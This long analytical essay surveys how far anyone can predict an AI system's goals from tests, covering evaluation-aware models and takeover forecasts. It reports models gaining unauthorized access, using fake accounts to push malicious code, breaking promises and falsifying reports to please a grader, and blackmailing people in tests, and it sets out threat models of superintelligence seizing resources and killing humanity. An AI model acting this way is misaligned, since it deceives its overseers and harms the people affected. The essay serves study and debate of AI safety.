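The second conclusion is that Bostrom isn't worried enough. If we can't grasp what a superintelligence might plan, we should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned against us. Even benefits from AI shouldn't reassure us, since they might be part of the plan. Danaher thinks testers' narrow view gives this conclusion some support.

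However, it runs into Oppy's objection. If a superintelligence's plans were completely beyond our understanding, we couldn't predict that it would seize resources or deceive its testers, and those predictions are the reason for the alarm. Bostrom's argument depends on people understanding such a system well enough to foresee its strategy.

Danaher thinks the dispute depends on which possibilities we should take seriously. He suggests that when humanity's survival is at stake, a probability of 0.05 or 0.1 may be high enough to take seriously, though an infinitesimal one is not. By that standard, the system that passed every test is still too dangerous to release, even though it is probably benevolent.

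## Predicting behavior in situations no one has observed

Passing every test shows how a system behaves in the situations tested. To predict its behavior elsewhere, an observer needs to know its goals and how it would interpret the new situation. The same test results can fit several different accounts of both.

### What a record of behavior can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer could predict about an agent's behavior under favorable conditions. They assume that the agent always chooses the action it expects to bring the most utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the observer can measure this utility. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of every action in the environment where the observer watched it, and that the observer has unlimited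 data on those effects.

The observer already knows what the agent wants, so the ambiguity about rewards doesn't arise here. But two agents can agree about what happens while holding different beliefs about what causes it, and they may then act differently when something changes.

In one example, an AI prescribes treatment A or B for a disease, and its goal is to help as many patients as possible recover. Five types of patient are equally common, but nobody can tell the types apart in advance. Two of the types naturally have blood pressure at a certain level.

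| Type | Already at that blood pressure? | Recovers with A? | Recovers with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

B cures three types and A cures two, so the AI prescribes B. It also tried A while learning, so the observer has data on both. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment at the new blood pressure.

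The AI might believe that, if patients take the drug, types 3 and 5 would recover with B and none of the three types would recover with A. B would then cure 80 percent of patients and A 20 percent. Or it might believe that all three would recover with A and none with B, so that A would cure 80 percent and B 40 percent. Both sets of beliefs are correct about patients who don't take the drug, and both lead the AI to prescribe B to them. For patients who take the drug, the second set would lead it to switch to A.

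To find the limits, the observer can work out each treatment's worst case. B is sure to cure types 1 and 4, or 40 percent of patients. In B's worst case, it cures nobody else, while A cures type 4 and all three uncertain types, or 80 percent. B's advantage over A is then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In A's worst case, it cures only type 4 while B cures everyone, so A's advantage over B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out A only if B cured more patients than A even in B's worst case, and vice versa. Neither condition holds, so the AI might choose either treatment.

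Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, these amount to the same thing. When a change fixes some feature of the situation at a known value, the observer can rule out action *a* if there is another action *b* for which:

P(match and success, with *b*) > P(match and success, with *a*) + P(no match, with *a*)

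A "match" is an observed case that already had the new value. The left side is calculated as if *b* would fail in every other case, and the right side as if *a* would succeed in all of them. If no *b* meets the condition, some beliefs that fit all the data would lead the agent to choose *a*. The formula is longer when the agent also knows other facts about each case.

The prediction therefore depends heavily on how familiar the new situation is. If the agent's choice doesn't affect which cases match the new situation, the observer can't rule out anything unless more than half of the observed cases match it. In the medical example, 40 percent of patients match. If more than two thirds had naturally been at the new blood pressure, and the recovery rates among those patients were the same, the observer could rule out A.

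Bellot and colleagues also calculated what happens when the observer knows less.

| What the observer knows | B's worst case | A's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The drug sets everyone's blood pressure to the known level | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs about ordinary patients may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI has its own idea of recovery, which it applies to at least 90 percent of patients who measurably recover | −0.64 | −0.82 |
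| The new patients are older, and for some unknown reason 90 percent are at that blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

A worst case of −1 means that the data don't limit how much better the other treatment might seem to the AI. The third row is closest to the problem of inferring values, because the observer no longer knows exactly what the agent wants. If nothing links the AI's idea of recovery to the measured one, both numbers fall to −1. An observer can improve the bounds by watching the agent in more environments, such as a trial where some patients take the drug.

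Behavior also reveals little about whether an agent thinks it is doing harm. In the example, the AI's behavior is consistent with a belief that anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of patients would have recovered with A but not with B. Behavior reveals even less about fairness. Suppose an AI counts as fair if it believes that each person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues proved that every possible record of behavior is consistent with an AI that is fair in this sense, so no record could show that an AI intends to be unfair. Nor could a record show that an AI is close to fair.

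Real agents sometimes have false beliefs about their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. An observer who assumed that Claude's beliefs were correct would conclude that it was willing to break into real systems. But if Claude believed its instructions, the break-ins show only that it was willing to attack simulated ones.

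### Behavior under test

An agent may respond to differences between tests and ordinary use. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on any signal that is more common in tests, even if the agent doesn't understand that it is being tested. The definition covers both the strategic system in Bostrom's treacherous turn and a system that has merely learned to respond to the way test questions look.

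Suppose two possible agents respond identically in every tested situation but differently in some other situation. Santos-Grueiro proved that no analysis of the test results can tell them apart. The probability of any set of results depends only on what the testers do and how the agent responds, and these are the same for both agents. The results are therefore equally likely whichever agent produced them, so they don't change the observer's odds between the two.

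This proof assumes that such a pair of agents exists and gives no probability for the badly behaved one. To show that one can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to follow the rules perfectly when a prompt clearly signaled an evaluation. Its behavior changed when the prompt only implied the same purpose. So people can build such a model with standard methods, but this experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces one.

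Santos-Grueiro also imagines a robot that must cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, the bridge has blue guardrails. Three kinds of robot would pass: one that avoids lava, one that can only find its way by following guardrails, and one that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. In ordinary use, the guardrails are missing half the time, and the second and third robots fail. The second fails because it can't find its way and the third because its objective is to save steps, so even a failure outside the tests wouldn't show which objective the robot had.

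An agent can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can recognize them. In the lava example, guardrails appear in half of the ordinary layouts, so a robot that uses them to recognize tests must behave in those layouts as it did in the tests. Testers can therefore learn more by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

The possibility that a model recognizes tests has already affected how people interpret real results. In an exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's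 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could a greater ability to recognize tests. If training is the cause, the newer models should also behave better in ordinary use, but there is no reason to expect this if the cause is test recognition.

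### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers can also ask a model about situations it has never been in. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

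They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next, around an average μ(*x*) with a standard deviation σ(*x*). The probability that the language model prefers *x* to *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the average utility is 1 for *x* and 0 for *y*, and both standard deviations are 1, the language model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time.

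Mazeika and colleagues fitted such utilities to language models' answers. The larger the model, the better the utilities predicted answers that had not been used to fit them. Larger models were also less likely to prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed such a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random answers. Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

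Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems. The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary. But a model could give consistent answers because it reproduces opinions from its training text, or because it says what it predicts its trainers would like. In either case, its answers wouldn't be a reliable guide to what it would do with real power over lives. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may even deny valuing some countries' people over others when asked directly.

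In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys meant to measure which culture's values a language model shares. They tested whether the answers are stable when the survey's design changes, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They found the answers unstable and concluded that such surveys need systematic checks before people rely on them.

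These results are less contradictory than they look. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would have counted as indifferent. Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* 90 percent of the time with one wording and 30 percent with another. The average of 60 percent can fit into a coherent ranking, but it would poorly predict the model's choices with either wording, let alone a new one.

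Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities with models' answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the question is still hypothetical. In another experiment, larger models expressed a stronger dislike of futures in which their preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean current models actively resist such changes. Testing that would require giving a model an opportunity to resist and watching what it does.

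### Inferring objectives from what models write

Other researchers infer a model's priorities from how it responds to a task. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses situations in which honesty conflicts with kindness. For example, someone who has baked a cake asks how it tasted, and the speaker thinks it deserves one star out of five. The model chooses among eight replies, made from four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both informative and kind often choose an indirect reply, such as saying the cake was "not amazing".

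Murthy and colleagues fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech. In the formula, speakers weigh three aims: informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the first two in a certain way. In most cases, models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to informing than to pleasing. But telling a model to be kind or informative changed its priorities considerably, and more than the same instructions changed people's. An observer who had seen a model under only one set of instructions would therefore have a poor idea of its priorities under another.

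In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They first trained models to write less toxic text by rewarding them according to a toxicity classifier. They then compared each trained model's outputs with the original model's and looked for a reward function that scored the trained model's outputs higher. Many functions do this, so they gave extra weight to pairs that their current reward function ranked wrongly or scored almost equally, and required a wider gap between the two scores.

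Patel and colleagues proved that these requirements exclude some reward functions. This result is weaker than it seems, because doubling every reward doubles every gap and leaves the preferences unchanged. Requiring a wider gap therefore narrows the possible preferences only if the size of the rewards is also limited. The method does include a penalty on large corrections. When Patel and colleagues used the inferred rewards to fine-tune language models to be less toxic, toxicity fell nearly as much as it did with the original classifier.

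The researchers could check their answer because they knew which reward had shaped the model. But a model can learn to produce what its training rewarded without having that as its objective. A model whose objective is to avoid toxic language and one whose objective is to get high scores from the classifier could write the same polite sentences.

### Changing the situation or the agent's beliefs

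An intervention can separate objectives that have so far led to the same behavior, as swapping the rooms behind two doors did. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that navigated grids. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to pick up a key to open it. It reached the goal every time. We would expect this if its only objective were to reach the goal, but also if it were drawn to keys.

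They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its inefficient moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. By contrast, rotating or reflecting the grids did not significantly affect how well it navigated. Its record was therefore a better basis for predicting its behavior in rotated grids than in grids with useless keys, and nobody could have learned this from the locked-door trials alone.

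Researchers can also change what the agent believes about a situation without changing the situation itself. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores a language model's work. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes will behave like one that cares about the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to distinguish the two kinds of model by giving models false beliefs about the grader.

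In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the second copy's documents these preferences were swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy writes in the style the grader prefers in its documents, the model is following the grader rather than the users. In other versions, the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership or with EU law.

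Højmark and colleagues first tried changing beliefs about only one authority, but the models tended to assume that the others agreed. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favor it too. If the researchers had instead stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might have taken the statement as a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

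Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about how well the method recognizes a model that favors its users.

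They then studied four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later copies sided more with the grader in conflicts over coding style. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the copies changed much less. This makes it less likely that the later copies were simply better at absorbing the documents.

Højmark and colleagues also gave an early and a late copy conflicting beliefs about honesty. In each case, the documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

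| Copy of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the job | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The second column shows that the late copy's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. An observer who had seen only the third column would have judged it the more honest of the two copies. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

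This is some of the best evidence so far about what a language model is trying to do, because the researchers changed the relevant belief and measured the effect. Several objectives would still fit the results. The late copy may be pursuing high scores for their own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. The researchers tested a narrow range of tasks on copies of o3 that had no safety training, so we can't tell from the results how often the released model would break a promise.

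### Looking inside the model

Two agents that behave identically in every test may still work differently inside. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity. In larger models, these predictions explained the model's choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests the model represents how much it favors an outcome, although a representation of how much *people* favor it might look similar.

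Arghal and colleagues, who had decoded GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of the grid, also tried to decode its plans. After the model had reasoned about what to do, their decoder predicted its first move correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The decoder was much less useful for predicting the rest of the plan, getting all of the first five moves right at most 7 percent of the time.

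Decoding information from a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of this activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the model had relied on the replaced activity, its moves should have changed. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the points where the classifiers had decoded the map, had no effect.

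Højmark and colleagues describe a more successful intervention by Anthropic, whose researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When they suppressed it during training tasks, the model behaved differently and earned lower rewards, which is good evidence that the representation was affecting its behavior. In an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, they found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of the training episodes they sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. An evaluator who relied on what the model wrote would have missed these signs.

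Such measurements could distinguish between the agents in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which applies only to evidence from behavior. But the evaluator has to know what an internal signal means, and usually learns this by comparing the signal with observed behavior. The signal may mean something else in a situation unlike those in which the behavior was observed.

### How evaluators judge the evidence

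Developers now combine these kinds of evidence to predict whether a model will do serious harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning undetected harmful objectives or tendencies that show up across many situations. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, exercises in which it deliberately used adversarial training processes, the details of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behavior and internal workings. Unlike someone inferring the values of a god, Anthropic can draw on earlier cases, but how much they reveal depends on how closely a new model resembles the old ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

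Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. By Wykstra's condition, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

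Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the prediction mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. The models might be harmless because they couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan, whatever their objectives. That is a good reason to expect little harm from those models, but it is almost no evidence about their objectives, and it won't apply to a model that can carry out such a plan.

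## Judging claims about what a superintelligence would choose

A superintelligence could carry out plans that today's models can't, so a forecast of how it would treat people has to be based on what it would want. Nobody has a real one to observe, and imagining how one would behave provides no evidence of what it would want, so forecasters need other grounds for their claims.

### Three grounds for a forecast

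*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. The first is design. If its makers can reliably give it a goal, it will pursue that goal, so we can learn something about its behavior in advance by finding out who will build it and what they want. The second is inheritance. A superintelligence that began as a detailed copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. The third is usefulness. Some things help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence would probably seek them whatever its goal was.

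What developers intend is currently a weak basis for predicting what a superintelligence would choose. Developers train their models instead of writing goals into them, and the experiments on o3 showed that a model can do what its grader rewards even when it believes its developers want something else. Inheritance of human motives has become harder to judge since 2012, because Bostrom had copied brains in mind and today's language models learn from human writing. Much of the later dispute is about how many human motives a model picks up from that writing.

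### Whether intelligence brings good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could in principle have nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

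Bostrom gives several replies to the objection that a wise enough agent would discover what is morally right and then do it. If Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, an agent could know that cruelty is wrong and not care. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

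Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. For example, he could move all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

These replies show that a brilliant agent with terrible goals is possible, but not that one is likely. Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still think that most minds capable of advanced science would also develop moral insight and act on it. But to conclude that a superintelligence would spare us, they would also have to assume, based on their own moral views, that sparing us is right. If morality required creating as much happiness as possible, for instance, a superintelligence might replace us with beings that are easier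 to make happy.

### What almost any goal would make useful

An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires more resources. These things also help agents with many other goals. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents would therefore seek these things, even if they didn't value them for their own sake.

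An agent with a modest goal might still keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again, because each count would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. It would keep counting unless counting had a downside or it had a better use for the resources.

The thesis has exceptions. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence, and one whose rivals already hold the available resources may have nothing to gain by expanding. An agent might even change its final goals, for example by coming to value keeping its promises so that others will trust it. Bostrom adds that the thesis doesn't predict particular actions, since a superintelligence might find ways of getting what it needs that we would never think of.

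Instrumental convergence makes it easier to predict what a superintelligence would do, but harder to infer its values from what it did. A superintelligence that loved people and one that cared only about pi would probably both build huge power stations, so the power stations wouldn't help us tell them apart. We would learn more from whether it built a power station when doing so meant destroying a city.

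Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence with a goal like calculating pi would often have reason to take unlimited resources and remove possible threats, and that people could be both a resource and a threat. This follows if its final goals give no weight to people's lives. A superintelligence that cared about people would also want resources, but it would have a reason not to kill anyone to get them.

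### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

People can sometimes predict what a much more intelligent agent will achieve even when they can't predict its actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, illustrates this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) with an imagined chess game between the champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so he would make the same guess about either player's next move, but he confidently predicts that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend may not know where the friend will turn, but can predict that they will reach the airport.

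People who study AI risk call this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found that he couldn't write a story about a person whose intelligence had been greatly amplified. Suppose a weak chess player assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might make, and a second machine picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On any given turn, the player assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to have a good chance against the second machine.

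Yudkowsky can make his prediction because he knows that Kasparov wants to win. Suppose instead there is a 50 percent chance that somebody has bribed Kasparov to lose. If he wins 95 percent of the games he tries to win and 1 percent of those he tries to lose, his chance of winning is 48 percent. If he were a much stronger player, and those figures were 99.9 percent and 0.1 percent, his chance of winning would still be only 50 percent. Greater ability makes the result easier to predict only when the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

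### Whether an AI that took over would spare humanity

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would kill everyone. Living things contain energy it could use, and collecting all the Sun's light would freeze Earth. It could take energy from both the Sun and Earth, as long as each supplied more than it took to collect. People might also build a second superintelligence to compete with it.

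In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues that we can't expect a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight just because it would give up very little by doing so. Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. A man with $170 billion won't give you $77 just because you ask, though that is about the same share of his wealth.

The comparison shows that an agent can refuse to give up even a tiny amount. But a superintelligence that blocked the sunlight would be killing people to gain the equivalent of $77, and very few billionaires would do that. Most people see a great moral difference between refusing to give someone money and killing them for it. We would have to know a superintelligence's values to know whether it would see that difference.

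Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already drawn the opposite conclusion from such small numbers in a comment on Soares's essay. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and that keeping Earth livable would probably delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. With so little to gain, even a slight preference about whether people live or die would matter more than the resources. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on protecting nature, or even on respecting gods they don't believe in.

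If keeping people alive takes a billionth of an AI's resources, whether the AI does it depends on whether it cares enough to give up that much. The sunlight figure helps us estimate this threshold, but not how likely an AI is to care enough to meet it.

Soares thinks it very unlikely. In his view, making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share our values completely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. The book's online supplements address several hopes about AI's concern for us:

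- An AI might value people for what they produce, such as new truths. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* replies that a superintelligence could find cheaper ways to get nearly anything that flourishing people provide.
- An AI might preserve us as conservationists preserve nature. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* calls the wish to preserve nature a peculiarity of human history that AIs probably won't share.
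- An AI might have a few humanlike drives. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* suggests that it might then keep an edited version of humanity, just as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

The third reply is the most important because it applies even if an AI cares about something like people. The AI would still have to care about the people who actually exist and about what they want. Christiano answers that this kind of concern isn't strange. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and they give up more than a millionth of their resources for weaker creatures. This single example is some evidence, but natural selection produced it, and how far it applies to AI depends on whether training works in a similar way.

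Christiano puts the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly because AIs might fight each other or because weak AIs might need to kill people to win. He also thinks some AIs might dislike people or be too impatient to accept a delay.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research considers what would happen if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He estimates that about half of living people would die and that the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

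| Cause | Chance that it leads to extinction |
|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion makes Earth unlivable | 15% |
| The AIs actively want to kill people, or to alter them drastically | 4% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone | 5% |

These add up to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. That adds another 26 percent or so, for a total of about half.

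The first row depends most on the AIs' values. Greenblatt thinks there is a 0.85 chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 0.2 chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were racing each other. The chance that they have such a motive and it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. He raises this to about 0.75 to allow for AIs that care more or don't want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of people, which includes the 15 percent for extinction.

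Greenblatt also counts the possibility that the AIs would keep people alive for a reward from someone else, such as an alien civilization, rather than out of kindness. In that case, the forecast depends on what that party values and on whether the AIs want what it offers.

A reader who commented on the notes accepts much of this reasoning but puts the probability that the AIs care even a little, counting such rewards, at only 0.10 to 0.15. Replacing 0.85 with 0.125, the midpoint of that range, lowers the 0.68 to 0.10. The reader argues that if developers had succeeded in making an AI care about people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. An AI whose training had gone partly right might fill the world with crude simulated humans who constantly praise it.

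This argument treats the takeover as evidence of the AI's values, and it works well as an argument that the AI doesn't care deeply about people. Suppose that 60 percent of possible AIs care deeply about people and would take over with probability 0.1, while the rest don't care and would take over with probability 0.5. If an AI takes over, the probability that it cares falls from 0.6 to 0.23. But an AI that would give up only a millionth of its resources for people has almost as much reason to take over as one that would give up nothing. A takeover is therefore little evidence against the slight concern that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind.

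| Forecaster | What happens after a takeover | Main assumption about the AI's values |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | It gives no weight to the lives of existing people |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die | Many kinds of mind would care slightly, one way or the other |
| Greenblatt | About half of people die, with a 25% chance of extinction | There is an 85% chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive |

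All three would change their forecasts a lot if they changed their minds about the assumptions in the last column. Greenblatt's assumption is the easiest to check because he gives it a number, which readers can replace with their own.

### What evolution suggests about training

Yudkowsky and Soares support their assumption by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but that isn't what people want most. For example, they eat ice cream and use condoms. Developers train AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce unintended goals too, which they describe as "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

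Predicting extinction is consistent with being unable to predict an AI's goals. Someone who can't predict the winning lottery number can still predict that your ticket will lose. But the prediction about AI assumes that few of the possible goals would lead an AI to spare people, and that training doesn't strongly favor those few. Counting goals is therefore not enough to estimate the chance of being spared, which also depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. Suppose ten out of a million possible goals would lead an AI to spare people. If training were equally likely to produce any of the million, the chance of being spared would be 1 in 100,000. If training made each of the ten 100,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance would be about one half.

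Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, reject the comparison with evolution in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that natural selection could shape human motives only through genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the model directly and so is more like learning in a human brain. For example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too.

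Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the difference but draw the opposite conclusion from it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's supplements, points out that the instructions for building a person had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly, and the simplest way to make them seem friendly may have been to make them actually friendly. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate patterns in a model, so it depends less on that shortcut. Just as a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, it might learn to imitate friendly people without becoming friendly.

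Barnett and colleagues are right that the precision of gradient descent gives developers close control over what a model does in the cases they train it on, but several motives can lead to the same behavior in those cases. The supplement shows how a model could seem friendly without being friendly, but doesn't establish how often that happens. *natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023) points out that training a model with a certain reward won't necessarily make that reward its goal. This point doesn't depend on a comparison with evolution.

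*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* recommends animal breeding as another comparison. Like developers, and unlike natural selection, breeders choose the traits they want, so dogs are a more hopeful example than people. But breeders have had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and they were working with animals less intelligent than themselves.

### Whether the case for extinction can be tested

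Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. They call their theory unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it, and compare it to theology because it consists of long chains of reasoning about imaginary, all-powerful beings. Millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations unlike any in training, and rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its motives were.

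Barnett and colleagues think this reply would justify any suspicion. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies may be generous or may be trying to poison the office, and nobody should believe the second without specific evidence. But we trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other, so the poisoning theory has a tiny prior probability. We know less about an unfamiliar kind of agent, so the same cookies from one would be less reassuring.

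S.K., who replied to Barnett and colleagues, adds that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, the absence of attempts is only weak evidence that models lack hostile aims, like the clean test record in Danaher's comparison with skeptical theism.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite some bad behavior as evidence of "alien drives". AI models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users into delusions, and xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, and so better evidence of human drives. S.K. mentions a stranger example, the fascination with spirals shown by OpenAI's GPT-4o and some of Anthropic's models.

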